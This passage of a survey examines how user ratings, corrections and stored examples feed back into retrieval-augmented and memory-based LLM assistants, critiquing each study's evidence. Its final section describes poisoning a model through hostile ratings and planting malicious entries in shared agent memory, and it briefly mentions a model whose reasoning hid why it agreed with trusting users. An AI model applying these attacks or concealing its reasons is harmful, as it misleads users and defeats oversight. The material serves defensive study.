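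Each record $(q, d, s)$ contains a past question, a document, and a signal from −1 to +1 for how useful the document was in answering the question. Copilot DECO prompts the language model to cite its sources, and FLAIR applies the user's rating to the documents cited in the answer.

Only 2.4% of interactions about Azure SQL Database, a Microsoft cloud database, and 4.4% of those about Microsoft Fabric, a data-analysis service, had feedback. FLAIR therefore adds synthetic questions. A language model reads each passage and writes questions that the passage answers, then checks them by trying to answer them from the document. Each question becomes a record with a signal of +1. The record applies to a single passage, whereas a user's rating applies to the whole document.

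When a new question arrives, FLAIR gives each candidate a similarity score and a vote score. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. FLAIR converts it with the formula

$$\text{vscore} = \frac{1}{2 - \text{cosine similarity}}$$

so a cosine of 1 gives 1, and a cosine of 0 gives 0.5.

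To get the similarity score, FLAIR ranks the candidates in several ways, such as by how well their titles or contents match the question. It then combines the ranks:

$$\text{rrf}(d) = \sum_{\text{lists}} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank of } d}$$

The vote score is an average over past questions that resemble the new question $u$:

$$\text{vote}(d) = \frac{\sum_i \text{vscore}(u, q_i)\, s_i}{\text{number of records counted}}$$

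A record counts only if its vscore is at least a threshold $T$. If Copilot DECO has reworded the question, the average includes both versions. A document with no relevant records gets a vote of 0. FLAIR discards candidates with negative votes and sorts the rest by vote, breaking ties by similarity score.

### A small case

Suppose the shop's search engine passes two documents to the language model, and a customer asks about returning headphones after three weeks. The engine ranks three candidate documents by title and by content, and the two rankings are the same. One earlier customer disliked an answer that cited last year's policy, and another liked an answer that cited the current one. The threshold is 0.75.

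| Document | Rank on both lists | Similarity score | Past rating, with cosine to the new question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's returns policy | 1 | 2/61 = 0.0328 | Thumbs-down, 0.9 | −1/1.1 = −0.91 |
| Delivery terms | 2 | 2/62 = 0.0323 | None | 0 |
| Current returns policy | 3 | 2/63 = 0.0317 | Thumbs-up, 0.8 | 1/1.2 = +0.83 |

Without the votes, the model would receive last year's policy and the delivery terms. The votes replace last year's policy with the current one, which ranks first, ahead of the delivery terms. A rating from a question about returning a sofa, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, would have a vscore of 0.67 and would not count.

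The vote is an average, so one thumbs-up moves a document as far as a hundred would if the questions were equally similar. A single thumbs-down can remove a document that has no positive records.

Synthetic questions can offset a thumbs-down, but this can also keep the wrong document in the results. If last year's policy also had two synthetic questions with a vscore of 0.8 each, its vote would be (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.91)/3, or +0.23, and it would stay above the delivery terms. A synthetic question shows what a document is about, not whether it is still correct, so an outdated policy gets positive votes on the questions it now answers wrongly.

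### FLAIR on repeated and new questions

Zhang and colleagues tested FLAIR on past questions from the two Microsoft services. In the tests that measured recall, they treated the documents cited in the original answer as the correct ones and calculated the share of them that the search found again.

The test included 23 repeated questions with liked answers for Azure SQL and 103 for Fabric. Recall among the top three results rose from 0.62 to 1.00 for Azure SQL and from 0.56 to 0.99 for Fabric. These gains prove little, because the store already contained each test question with its rating. Each question matched its stored copy perfectly, so the documents cited in the liked answer got the highest possible vote unless another rating lowered it. The test then counted those same documents as correct. A simple list of past questions and their cited documents would have done as well.

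When 48 Azure SQL questions and 180 Fabric questions with disliked answers were repeated, FLAIR returned almost none of the documents retrieved before. Nobody had identified the right documents for these questions, so the test can't show that the replacements were better. The test also used ratings without synthetic questions, so it didn't cover cases where synthetic votes keep a disliked document in the results.

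Unrated questions similar to a liked one are a better test of whether ratings help other users. For 55 Azure SQL questions and 255 Fabric questions, recall was higher with ratings than without them, and highest at a threshold of 0.75, the lowest of the three tried. But the "correct" documents came from old answers that nobody had rated, so FLAIR would also score well for finding a bad source again.

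Votes should have little effect on questions unlike any earlier ones. In a test with 1,588 Azure SQL questions and 3,848 Fabric questions, thresholds of 0.75 and above changed the results little, while thresholds of 0.45 to 0.65 changed them more. This is partly because unrelated texts have a vscore of about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.45 lets in votes on almost any question.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 6,000 questions that a language model wrote from the Azure SQL documents. An automatic rater gave five stars if the search found the document the question was based on and one star if it didn't. The table shows how often that document was among the first ten results, with a threshold of 0.75 for ratings.

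| Records used | Repeated questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% |
| Synthetic questions | 70% | 70% |
| Ratings | 75% | 58% |
| Both | 81% | 70% |

Ratings helped with repeated questions but not with new ones, where nearly all the gain came from the synthetic questions. That gain may not carry over to questions that engineers write, because a language model wrote both the test questions and the synthetic ones from the same documents. In the test on repeated liked questions, adding only synthetic questions lowered top-three recall from 0.62 to 0.50 for Azure SQL and barely changed it for Fabric.

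Zhang and colleagues say that the changed rankings helped several Microsoft teams find outdated documents and missing details. They report no A/B test of whether engineers got better answers.

### Written corrections in a second index

Unlike a vote, a written correction can supply information that none of the documents contain. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes FLARE, an Intel system that stores such corrections in a second search index.

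A language model reads a user's comment along with the conversation and writes a short version of the question, a factual statement and, if the comment suggests one, a general rule about style. In one example, the assistant names Joe Biden as the US president and the user replies, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump." FLARE turns this into a statement that Trump is president as of 2025. GPT-4o then merges repeated or conflicting entries and filters out comments that wouldn't help.

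When someone asks a similar question, FLARE adds the stored fact to the retrieved documents and the style rule to the model's instructions. The headphone buyer's comment, "wrong policy", would probably produce no fact, because the model has instructions to leave that field empty if a comment doesn't answer the question.

Pelc and colleagues tested FLARE on trivia about events in 2024 and 2025, collecting people's feedback on 70 questions and testing on 30 others. The average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. With so few test questions, six or seven answers moving from the lowest score to the highest would account for the whole gain. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers derived the test questions from the 70 that had feedback. For example, one stored fact is that Zoe Saldaña was the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting Oscar, and one test question is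 which first-time nominee did so. The result therefore mainly shows that the model can use a correction that contains the answer.

A test on 68 items from fictional dialogues has a similar weakness. The researchers removed 30% of the background text, then generated feedback from answers based on the full text. The average score rose from 4.0 to 5.0, but the feedback had restored some of the removed information.

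The third test used 210 comments collected over a year from users of an Intel assistant for wireless technology who had disliked an answer. For 80 reworded versions of earlier questions, FLARE found a relevant comment 95% of the time, but its answers used the comment only 61% of the time. For example, one user had explained that a manufacturer used only two of three models, but FLARE's answer still listed all three.

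### When a document takes the blame for the model's mistake

A rating of a generated answer applies to text that may draw on several sources, whereas a click in ordinary web search applies to a single document. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) says that turning such a rating into feedback on documents is challenging, and suggests studying how users interact with citations.

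In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) traced 377 wrong answers from a test system to the earliest step that had failed. In 93 of them, or about 25%, the first failure came when the language model wrote the answer, which gives a rough idea of how often a document would be blamed undeservedly. In the others, the system had split documents badly, missed the right passage or ranked it too low. An automatic method agreed with the human labels only 57.8% of the time, so developers can't easily automate this diagnosis.

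FLAIR has no step that checks whether a bad answer came from a bad document or from the model misreading a good one. Citations can make the problem worse, because a model that misreads the current returns policy, for example, will probably still cite it. The policy then gets a negative vote and may drop out of the results for similar questions. If it does, it can no longer receive the positive votes that would bring it back.

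FLARE doesn't change the ranking of the original documents, so a complaint can't keep one of them from being retrieved, but a wrong document stays in the prompt beside the correction. FeedbackQA largely avoids the problem because people rate the passage itself as the answer.

*EvoRAG* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct remedy. It searches a knowledge graph, a network of short facts such as "headphones have a refund period of 30 days". After an answer gets a rating, a language model scores how strongly each chain of retrieved facts supported the answer. The model also judges whether the chain contributed to the answer and whether the two contradict each other. The system changes the chain's facts only if the chain contributed and doesn't contradict the answer. If the graph contains "30 days" and the assistant replies "14 days", a thumbs-down doesn't change the fact, because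 the answer contradicts it.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, accuracy rose from 39% to 48%. But the ratings came from a language model that could see the correct answers, and few customers can see those. The researchers also generated the training questions from the parts of the graph they had retrieved for the test questions.

Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) assume in *STACKFEED* that an expert decides whether the model, the search or the document is at fault. Their system then edits the documents it identifies as causing the error. The expert can check what went wrong, but this takes longer than a click.

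### Votes on documents that have changed

FLAIR attaches users' ratings to whole documents so that the ratings remain when someone adds a paragraph or rearranges a section. They also remain when the information itself changes, so if the shop corrects "14 days" to "30 days" in the same file, the old thumbs-down still counts against the file.

FLAIR keeps only the most recent ratings for each document, up to 6 for Azure SQL and 18 for Fabric in the tests. New ratings eventually replace old ones, but a document that few people rate could keep an outdated vote for years. Zhang and colleagues describe no rule for dropping votes after a document is edited.

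Spoke, an earlier search product for companies' internal articles, limited how much old popularity could count. It added up only the five liked questions most similar to the new one and subtracted a similar total for disliked questions (Samdani, Rappolt and colleagues, 2019, *Practical User Feedback-driven Internal Search Using Online Learning to Rank*). If every like counted, a new article might need hundreds to overtake an outdated one with 300, but with only five counted, it can catch up after a few. The limit has a gap, because when a question is repeated word for word, the published algorithm can increase the weight of the existing vote, with no stated maximum.

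In simulations on 12 customers' past questions, Spoke's feedback method raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.71 to 0.77. The gain tended to be larger for customers with more questions per article.

FeedbackQA's reranker scores the current text each time, so an edited passage gets a new score without anyone clearing old votes. What the reranker has learned about good answers can still be out of date, and Li and colleagues offer no remedy.

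FLARE gives every retrieved comment equal weight, so it may use outdated advice. Pelc and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to take account of a comment's age and its author's expertise.

### Early favourites

In FLAIR, a user's rating counts towards a document only if the answer cites it, and an answer can cite only documents that reached the language model. Any positive vote ranks a document above all documents without votes. A well-liked but mediocre guide could therefore keep a better new one out of the results, much as Campos and colleagues' question-answering system could reinforce its own choices.

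FLAIR has two partial remedies. Synthetic questions give a new document positive votes before any user has rated it. FLAIR also limits how many passages it takes from each group with the same vote, which leaves room for passages from other groups. The tests don't measure how long a better new document takes to outrank an older, highly rated one.

Trying documents at random would give new ones a chance, but Samdani and colleagues rejected this for Spoke because users saw only one answer and were sensitive to its quality. Instead, when a user rejects an answer, Spoke sends the question to an expert at the company. The expert can choose another article or write a new one, and this choice counts for more than an ordinary user's vote. But if users accept an adequate old article, the question may never reach the expert, even if a better article exists.

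FeedbackQA's reranker only reorders the search model's five choices, so it can't move up a better passage in sixth place. FLARE doesn't use popularity votes, but it selects corrections with a fixed similarity threshold, so it can include an old correction just above the threshold and exclude a newer, better one just below it. Pelc and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose a more flexible ranking.

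### A false correction stored as a fact

Suppose the headphone buyer writes, "No, the refund period is 60 days," and is wrong. FLARE could store this as a fact and show it to the next customer. It could do the same with a deliberately false comment. FLARE prompts the language model for an accurate statement "based on the provided feedback", but the published process doesn't check that statement against the company's documents. Merging conflicting comments may help if another user has given the right period, but not if the buyer is the only one to comment. Pelc and colleagues propose expert review as future work.

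In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how bad corrections affect PatchRAG, a system that stores corrected answers with supporting passages and retrieves them for similar questions. They used three public question sets. Scores are out of 100, and the first row shows the system before it received expert corrections.

| Corrections added | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
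|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All correct | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% with a wrong answer | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% with a wrong answer | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% with a wrong answer | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |
| No answer given | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |

When a quarter of the corrections were wrong, the average scores fell only slightly, though some false corrections may still have caused serious errors on the affected questions. Wrong answers may have had less effect because the system stored each one next to a retrieved passage. When half the corrections were wrong, the HotpotQA score was lower than with no expert corrections.

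Corrections that did not include an answer lowered the scores on two of the three sets, so storing a bare complaint like "wrong policy" could be worse than discarding it. Bang and colleagues leave open how to handle conflicting corrections.

FLAIR and FeedbackQA don't turn comments into facts, so they avoid this fault, though dishonest or mistaken ratings can still distort their rankings. Fu and colleagues also let feedback change only how strongly their system favours the facts it already has and the shortcuts between them. They argue that feedback isn't enough evidence to verify a factual correction.

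Gupta and colleagues do change the documents, using feedback from experts or from software that checks whether code runs. On questions about news whose answers had changed, accuracy rose from 26% to 37%, so most answers were wrong even with reliable feedback. For a short returns policy, the shop could send the buyer's comment to the employee who maintains the file. If the comment is right, the employee can correct the policy for everyone, including customers whose questions don't resemble the buyer's.

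## Using rated answers and reasoning as examples in the prompt

Developers can also use ratings to fill a feedback store, from which the application copies past answers into later prompts.

### From a thumbs-up to a prompt

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Select the answers worth imitating. Most have a thumbs-up, and the rest are corrected versions of answers that users disliked.
2. Remove duplicates. Otherwise, five copies of one question about kettles could take every place in the prompt.
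3. Index each answer by its question, usually by storing the question's embedding.
4. When a new question arrives, find the stored questions most similar to it.
5. Copy those questions and their answers into the prompt, ahead of the new question.

Some companies sell the whole procedure as a service. Opper's *Automating In-Context Learning using Feedback* describes a product that saves answers with a thumbs-up or a high automatic score. The product gives priority to human feedback and manual corrections when it selects examples for the prompt.

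For the headphone buyer, the finished prompt might read:

> Answer the new question using the returns policy. Follow the style of the earlier answers, but if one conflicts with the policy, follow the policy.
>
> Returns policy: customers can return most items within 30 days of delivery.
>
> An earlier customer asked about a kettle that had arrived ten days before, and liked this answer: "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery, so there are 20 days left. The returns form is under My Orders."
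>
> Another asked about a lamp six weeks after delivery. Staff corrected the answer to: "I'm sorry, the 30 days have passed. If the lamp is faulty, tell us and we'll look into a repair."
>
> New question: can I still return headphones that arrived three weeks ago?

The examples show the model how much to say, where to count from and what to offer when the answer is no. The prompt also has to include the current policy, because the shop may have changed it since the customer rated the answer.

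### Storing the answer, the lesson or the reasoning

A developer can store the kettle case in three forms:

| Form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Yes. You have 30 days from delivery, so there are 20 days left." |
| Lesson | "For returns, count the days from delivery and compare them with the limit in the current policy." |
| Chain of thought | "The kettle arrived on 1 May and today is 11 May, so ten days have passed. The policy allows 30. The customer can return it." |

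The answer can be used unchanged, but it covers one case, and the model has to infer which parts apply to the next customer. The lesson covers many cases in few words, but it has to be written, usually by another model, and a mistake in it affects all of those cases. The chain of thought shows how to get from the policy to the answer, which helps when the next customer has different dates. However, it takes up the most space, and the customer who clicked thumbs-up probably never read it.

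### MemPrompt and the misread question

In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind around OpenAI's GPT-3, which often misinterpreted questions. Asked for a word similar to "good", it might answer "wood", which only sounds similar. They therefore had the model state its interpretation of the question along with its answer. A user who saw that the model had interpreted "similar to" as similar in sound could reply that it means similar in meaning. The system stored this comment with the question and added it to the prompt when a similar question came up.

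The user only needed to know what they had meant to ask, not the right answer. This avoids a common weakness of feedback, but it helps only when the model has misunderstood the question.

On questions about synonyms, homophones and other relations between words, GPT-3 identified the task correctly 37% of the time without the stored comments and 98% with them. Filling the prompt with the most recent comments, relevant or not, gave 80% accuracy and made the prompts cost about three times as much. The test had only five kinds of question, so one good comment could fix GPT-3's mistakes on a fifth of it.

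Moral questions were harder because similar cases can share few words. Faking a time sheet and telling your parents you're studying when you're at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but an ordinary similarity search may not match them. Stored comments retrieved with such a search raised the score from 34.4 to 38.5 out of 100. Madaan and colleagues then trained a model to predict the relevant comment and searched for that prediction instead, which raised the score to 45.2, so more than half of the total gain came from better retrieval.

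The researchers simulated users by taking comments from the datasets' annotations. They assumed one user at a time and no hostile feedback.

### Reports from Dosu and Amazon

Dosu sells an assistant that can label software teams' tickets. The same label can mean different things at different companies. For example, "enhancement" covers new features at one company but only improvements to existing features at Dosu. In *How Dosu Used LangSmith to Achieve a 30% Accuracy Improvement*, Stein explains that when a user adds a missing label or removes a wrong one, Dosu saves the correction as an example for that user's organisation. When it labels another ticket there, it searches the organisation's recent examples and puts the most similar ones in the prompt.

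Stein, Dosu's chief executive, reports that accuracy rose by over 30% within about a month of the release. The post appeared on the blog of LangChain, which makes the tool Dosu used. It gives no starting accuracy or number of tickets, and it reports no comparison group, so other changes to the product could have contributed. It also doesn't say whether the 30% is relative (for example, from 60% to 78%) or in percentage points (from 60% to 90%). Nor does it explain how Dosu measured accuracy. If Dosu counted every unchanged label as correct, measured accuracy would also rise when users stopped fixing labels.

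The result is still plausible because labelling suits this method unusually well. Each correction contains the right answer, comes from someone who knows the organisation's rules, and applies only within that organisation. A thumbs-up on a paragraph of advice has none of these advantages.

Amazon tested a version that does use thumbs. AWS's *Optimize query responses with user feedback using Amazon Bedrock embedding and few-shot prompting* describes a store of 6,000 questions with answers and ratings. For each new question, the system finds the ten most similar stored questions and shows them, with their thumbs up or down, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model first writes a better prompt for the new question, then answers using that prompt.

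Over 20 trials, the average satisfaction score rose from 0.8696 to 0.9063, with a p-value of 0.0008. The post promotes Bedrock, the AWS service that ran the models, and its design leaves several explanations open:

- No user rated the new answers. Satisfaction means that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had also written them, predicted a thumbs-up.
- The request for a better prompt ended with advice to "provide a clear, well-researched response based on accurate data and credible sources". The comparison answers came from the bare question, so this advice could explain the gain without any feedback.
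- The stored ratings come from a dataset called "synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise", which suggests generated comparisons rather than clicks in a product.
- In the published code, the judge receives the new answer in the place meant for the question and isn't told which question it answers.

The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two sets of scores, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. AWS could have found out by keeping the advice and removing the examples, or by swapping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. AWS nevertheless says in the post that HR departments can expect fewer misread policies, which the test didn't measure.

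### Stored feedback on new tasks

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with tasks from 11 public datasets, including legal questions, science news and creative writing. A language model played the user and commented on answers to one set of tasks. Each system then used the stored conversations to answer a different set.

Three of the systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, use a language model to turn past conversations into organised notes. Ai and colleagues compared them with plain search over the conversations and with the same model, Qwen3-8B, without memory. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the worst result on each dataset and 100 is the best.

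| System | General | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.2 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Plain search, whole conversations | 65.8 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
| Plain search, single messages | 57.6 | 70.5 | 46.4 |
| A-Mem | 62.4 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | too slow to finish | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| MemoryOS | 58.9 | 62.1 | 42.9 |

None of the three specialised systems consistently beat plain search. Ai and colleagues suggest this is because the systems were built to recall facts from long conversations, whereas feedback describes how well an earlier attempt went.

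Plain search did little better than no memory. The paper reports that systems with memory mostly outperformed the model alone, but in its detailed scores for Qwen3-8B, which group the tasks by subject and again by length, they did so in only 12 of 47 comparisons. Memory of the same conversations helped a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, in 11 of 20 comparisons by subject, compared with 6 of 20 for the smaller model.

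When the model retried a question after seeing comments on its answer, its average score on one set of writing tasks rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10. The comments helped little on other questions, even though the simulated user who wrote them could see a reference answer or marking criteria and so was better informed than most customers would be.

The plain search in the table, which compares embeddings, did better in all seven groups of tasks when the researchers stored each conversation whole and indexed it by its opening question than when they stored messages separately. A search that matches words did better with whole conversations in only four of the seven groups, so the advantage may not hold for every search engine.

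Ai and colleagues also tried simulated likes and clicks on "copy" and found the same general pattern. On the legal tasks, they added random errors to the satisfaction scores that produced the likes. As the errors grew, A-Mem and embedding-based search got clearly worse, while keyword search got only slightly worse.

### Learning from a correct verdict

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports much larger gains. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their assistant handled requests from 97 simulated bank customers, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. After each conversation, the model wrote a lesson of the form "when this happens, do that" and stored it for later attempts.

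In one condition, the model learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not guess the right action. In another, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| | Successes in 388 conversations | Solved on first attempt | Solved on fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 25 | 6 of 97 | – |
| Verdict only | 40 | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
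| Verdict and correction | 66 | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 |

For Mistral Large, a model that companies can run themselves, these totals are 1.6 and 2.6 times the baseline. With corrections, the success rate of Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each condition ran only once.

The verdicts came from a program that compared the bank's database with the correct final state, so they were never wrong. A customer's thumbs-up would be much less reliable, because bank customers can't see the database either. In Kongsilp's experiment on a related benchmark, customers often thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done.

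The tasks were also the same each time, although the simulated customers' wording varied. Mistral Large could use lessons from other tasks during the first round, because the store filled up as the round went on, but it solved only 5 or 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The results support storing lessons for recurring questions, such as refunds on headphones, but offer little evidence that a lesson helps with a different problem.

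Corrections helped far more than verdicts alone on hard tasks. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. But solutions learned from corrections were less stable. After solving a task, the model solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with verdicts alone.

### Lessons about what the judge wants

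*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also stores lessons from successes and failures, but a language model judges which is which. According to Tablan and colleagues, the paper reported gains on web and coding benchmarks. A system like this can collect lessons without waiting for user feedback, but the model's mistakes in judging can lead to wrong lessons.

In Gallego (2026), *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, the model keeps its lessons in text files with names such as "research_notes.txt". Before each task, it reads the list of file names and opens those that look relevant. After the task, it receives criticism and edits its notes. For example, it turns the criticism that the second paragraph lacked images mixing sound and colour into a general rule about mixing the senses.

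On a sequence of 12 writing and ethics tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 with feedback and notes, and 0.52 without either. These averages cover only the last task of each type, so they rest on very few scores. Another Claude model wrote the criticism and gave the scores using the same hidden marking scheme, so the notes gave Sonnet 4.5 information about the criteria it was scored on.

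That can be what a business wants. If a shop's manager dislikes long apologies, a note saying so should improve every answer by the manager's standards. But when customers judge the answers, a note may record that they like being told yes. Gallego found that having the model criticise and rewrite each answer cost more than using notes, for similar scores. The experiment didn't compare notes with storing the best past answers, so it can't show which form of memory works better.

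### Copying the mistakes in old answers

The more a stored question resembles the new one, the more closely the model tends to follow the stored answer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found this in a system that answers questions about health records, one that predicts a car's path and one that identifies network attacks. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and added some of its own attempts as it worked.

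| Attempts added to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none. To test whether errors in the examples were responsible, the researchers reran the driving system with the same examples but replaced the stored paths with the true ones. Performance improved immediately. When the system had stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened over time because bad paths led to more bad paths, which the system then stored.

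A language model's approval is comparable to users' ratings, since both are informative but often wrong. Adding examples that a language model had approved nearly doubled accuracy on health records but made driving worse than adding none, so a developer can't assume that a moderately reliable signal is good enough.

Lessons can also spread errors by leading to more faulty lessons. In Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), *More Memory, Worse Agents*, a model that follows a faulty lesson produces a faulty attempt and then writes another faulty lesson from it, so the error can persist after the original entry is gone. Wang and colleagues instead kept only the record of each attempt and its outcome, and had the model work out fresh guidance for each new task. Among the designs they compared, this gave the highest overall success on new tasks and the lowest average cost of model calls. Their finding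 supports storing records of attempts rather than lessons drawn from them, at least when the outcomes are known.

### A thumbs-up doesn't check the reasoning

When a stored chain of thought is used as an example, the model may follow its steps in later answers, so the steps need to be right as well as the conclusion. A thumbs-up is weak evidence that they are, because many products hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, and a customer who wants to return a speaker has no reason to read it even when it is shown.

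The written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Madaan and colleagues warn that a model can state a wrong understanding of a question and still answer correctly, or the reverse. This was rare in their word tasks. On moral questions, GPT-3 first had to name the issue, such as loyalty or harm, and the accuracy of the stated issue correlated only 0.36 with the accuracy of the verdict. More recently, Biddulph and Carroll trained a model to agree with trusting users, and its reasoning rarely mentioned the users' trust. A developer who stored that reasoning would have an incomplete account of why the model answered as it did.

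Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a speaker that arrived 21 days ago. The model reasons, "Electronics have a 60-day return period. 21 is less than 60, so the customer can return it." The real limit is 30 days, so the conclusion is still correct. The shop accepts the return, the customer clicks thumbs-up, and the system adds the reasoning to its stored prompt examples.

The next customer's headphones arrived 45 days ago. The search finds the speaker case, and the model follows the reasoning stored with it, concluding that the customer can return the headphones because 45 is less than 60. This time the answer is wrong. If the system had stored only the earlier answer, "Yes, you can still return the speaker", the model might have copied the "yes", but the prompt would not have given it a false limit. Storing a lesson drawn from the case, "electronics have 60 days", would be worse,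 because it would match questions about every electronic product the shop sells.

An outcome test wouldn't have caught this, since the first return went through. The developer needs either a question to which the true and false rules give different answers, such as one about a return after 45 days, or an employee who knows the policy to read the steps.

Xiong and colleagues' network system comes closest to a test of stored reasoning, because its entries contain the model's reasoning as well as the type of attack. Adding only entries that passed the check raised accuracy by about three points compared with adding none, but with 1,200 test cases that difference could be chance. They didn't test the same entries without the reasoning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning helped or harmed accuracy.

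A log of actions is safer to reuse than a chain of thought, because the logged actions happened even if the model's explanation of them is inaccurate. When handling a refund, for example, the application can record which document it opened, what limit it found there and whether the payment system accepted the refund.

### Which checks have helped

Checking an attempt's outcome before storing it has the best support, since it gave the highest score in all three of Xiong and colleagues' systems. They call this check human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each attempt with the known answer. A shop could similarly confirm that a refund reached the customer's account, though many questions have no such test.

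Deleting entries that lead to bad answers can help further. Xiong and colleagues score each answer $u$ and delete an entry once the model has used it more than $n$ times with a low average:

$$\frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_m}{m} \leq \beta, \qquad m > n$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the model has used the entry, and $\beta$ is the lowest acceptable average. With the reliable check, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged what to add and delete, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving. A poor judge deletes good examples, and deletion based on thumbs ratings could likewise remove a correct refund answer that customers dislike.

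The rule also misses false entries that are usually harmless. Suppose the shop deletes any entry that averages below 50% after ten uses, and eight of the next ten customers ask within 30 days of delivery. The false 60-day rule gives those eight the right answer, so it averages 80% and the shop keeps it. It can then mislead the next customer who asks on day 45.

Removing entries that the model rarely retrieves is less risky. In the health-records system with the reliable check, this cut the store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy. It saves space and search time, but it won't remove incorrect entries that the model retrieves often.

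Expert review is the obvious way to check stored reasoning, but none of these experiments tried it. The closest evidence is the large gain Tablan and colleagues got from correct action sequences, like those a good expert would supply. An expert could review the most frequently retrieved entries first, since those affect the most customers.

When a check finds a bad entry, deleting it may not be enough. The model may have copied it when writing other answers in the store, as in Xiong and colleagues' driving system, and lessons may repeat its rule in different words. The developer can find these copies and lessons only if the application logged which examples were in the prompt for each answer.

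## Malicious ratings and private text in shared feedback stores

When a shop reuses feedback, each customer can influence the answers other customers get. A dishonest customer can use this to spread false information, and reuse can also expose customers' private details.

### Teaching a model false facts through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests how far one hostile user can change a model trained on users' ratings. The attacker has an ordinary account and can prompt the model and like or dislike its answers, but can't see the training data or edit the model. The attacker also can't write the answers, so the model has to produce a false statement before the attacker can reward it.

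The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, mainly with KTO. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 rated answers came from the attacker. They then asked the model new questions, each with a true and a false option. When the false option was that an invented animal called a "wag" was real, the model chose it 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The attack also made the model favour code that doesn't check the identity of the website it connects to, and the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

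Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on such a test before release would not notice the attack.

A hundred hostile ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model the same way, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and don't cancel them out. The experiment didn't test dilution at the scale of a large product, which might have a million ratings.

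The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked what a wag was, it went back to its original answer even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was probably easier to promote because the model could already write it.

Training with DPO also gave a much smaller effect. The paper calls the results comparable to KTO's, but its figures are only 11% for the false option and 5% for open-ended answers. The experiments assume the developer trains directly on unfiltered ratings. They don't cover using a separate reward model combined with other rewards, as Meta did with hearts.

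### Planting entries in a shared memory

An attacker who can add entries to a feedback store can do harm without waiting for a training run. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked assistants that keep all users' past requests in one memory and copy similar ones into later prompts. The attacker, who can only send requests and read the replies, tries to make the assistant confuse two items when another user asks about one of them. For example, the assistant might look up the wrong patient's prescription.

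The attacker's requests produced the intended malicious record 98.2% of the time. The assistants then followed the planted reasoning in 76.8% of other users' requests about the chosen item, with rates from 57% on one health-records database to 98.9% for a shopping assistant. On unrelated requests, accuracy fell by less than two points for health records and shopping, but by ten points for general-knowledge questions.

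The paper describes user feedback as the basis for deciding what to store, but only the shopping assistant filtered its records, keeping those from successful purchases. The health-records and question-answering assistants stored everything. The memories were also small, with 50 honest requests and 15 attack requests in the health and shopping tests. Raising the number of honest requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one health database, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other. It made almost no difference to the shopping assistant.

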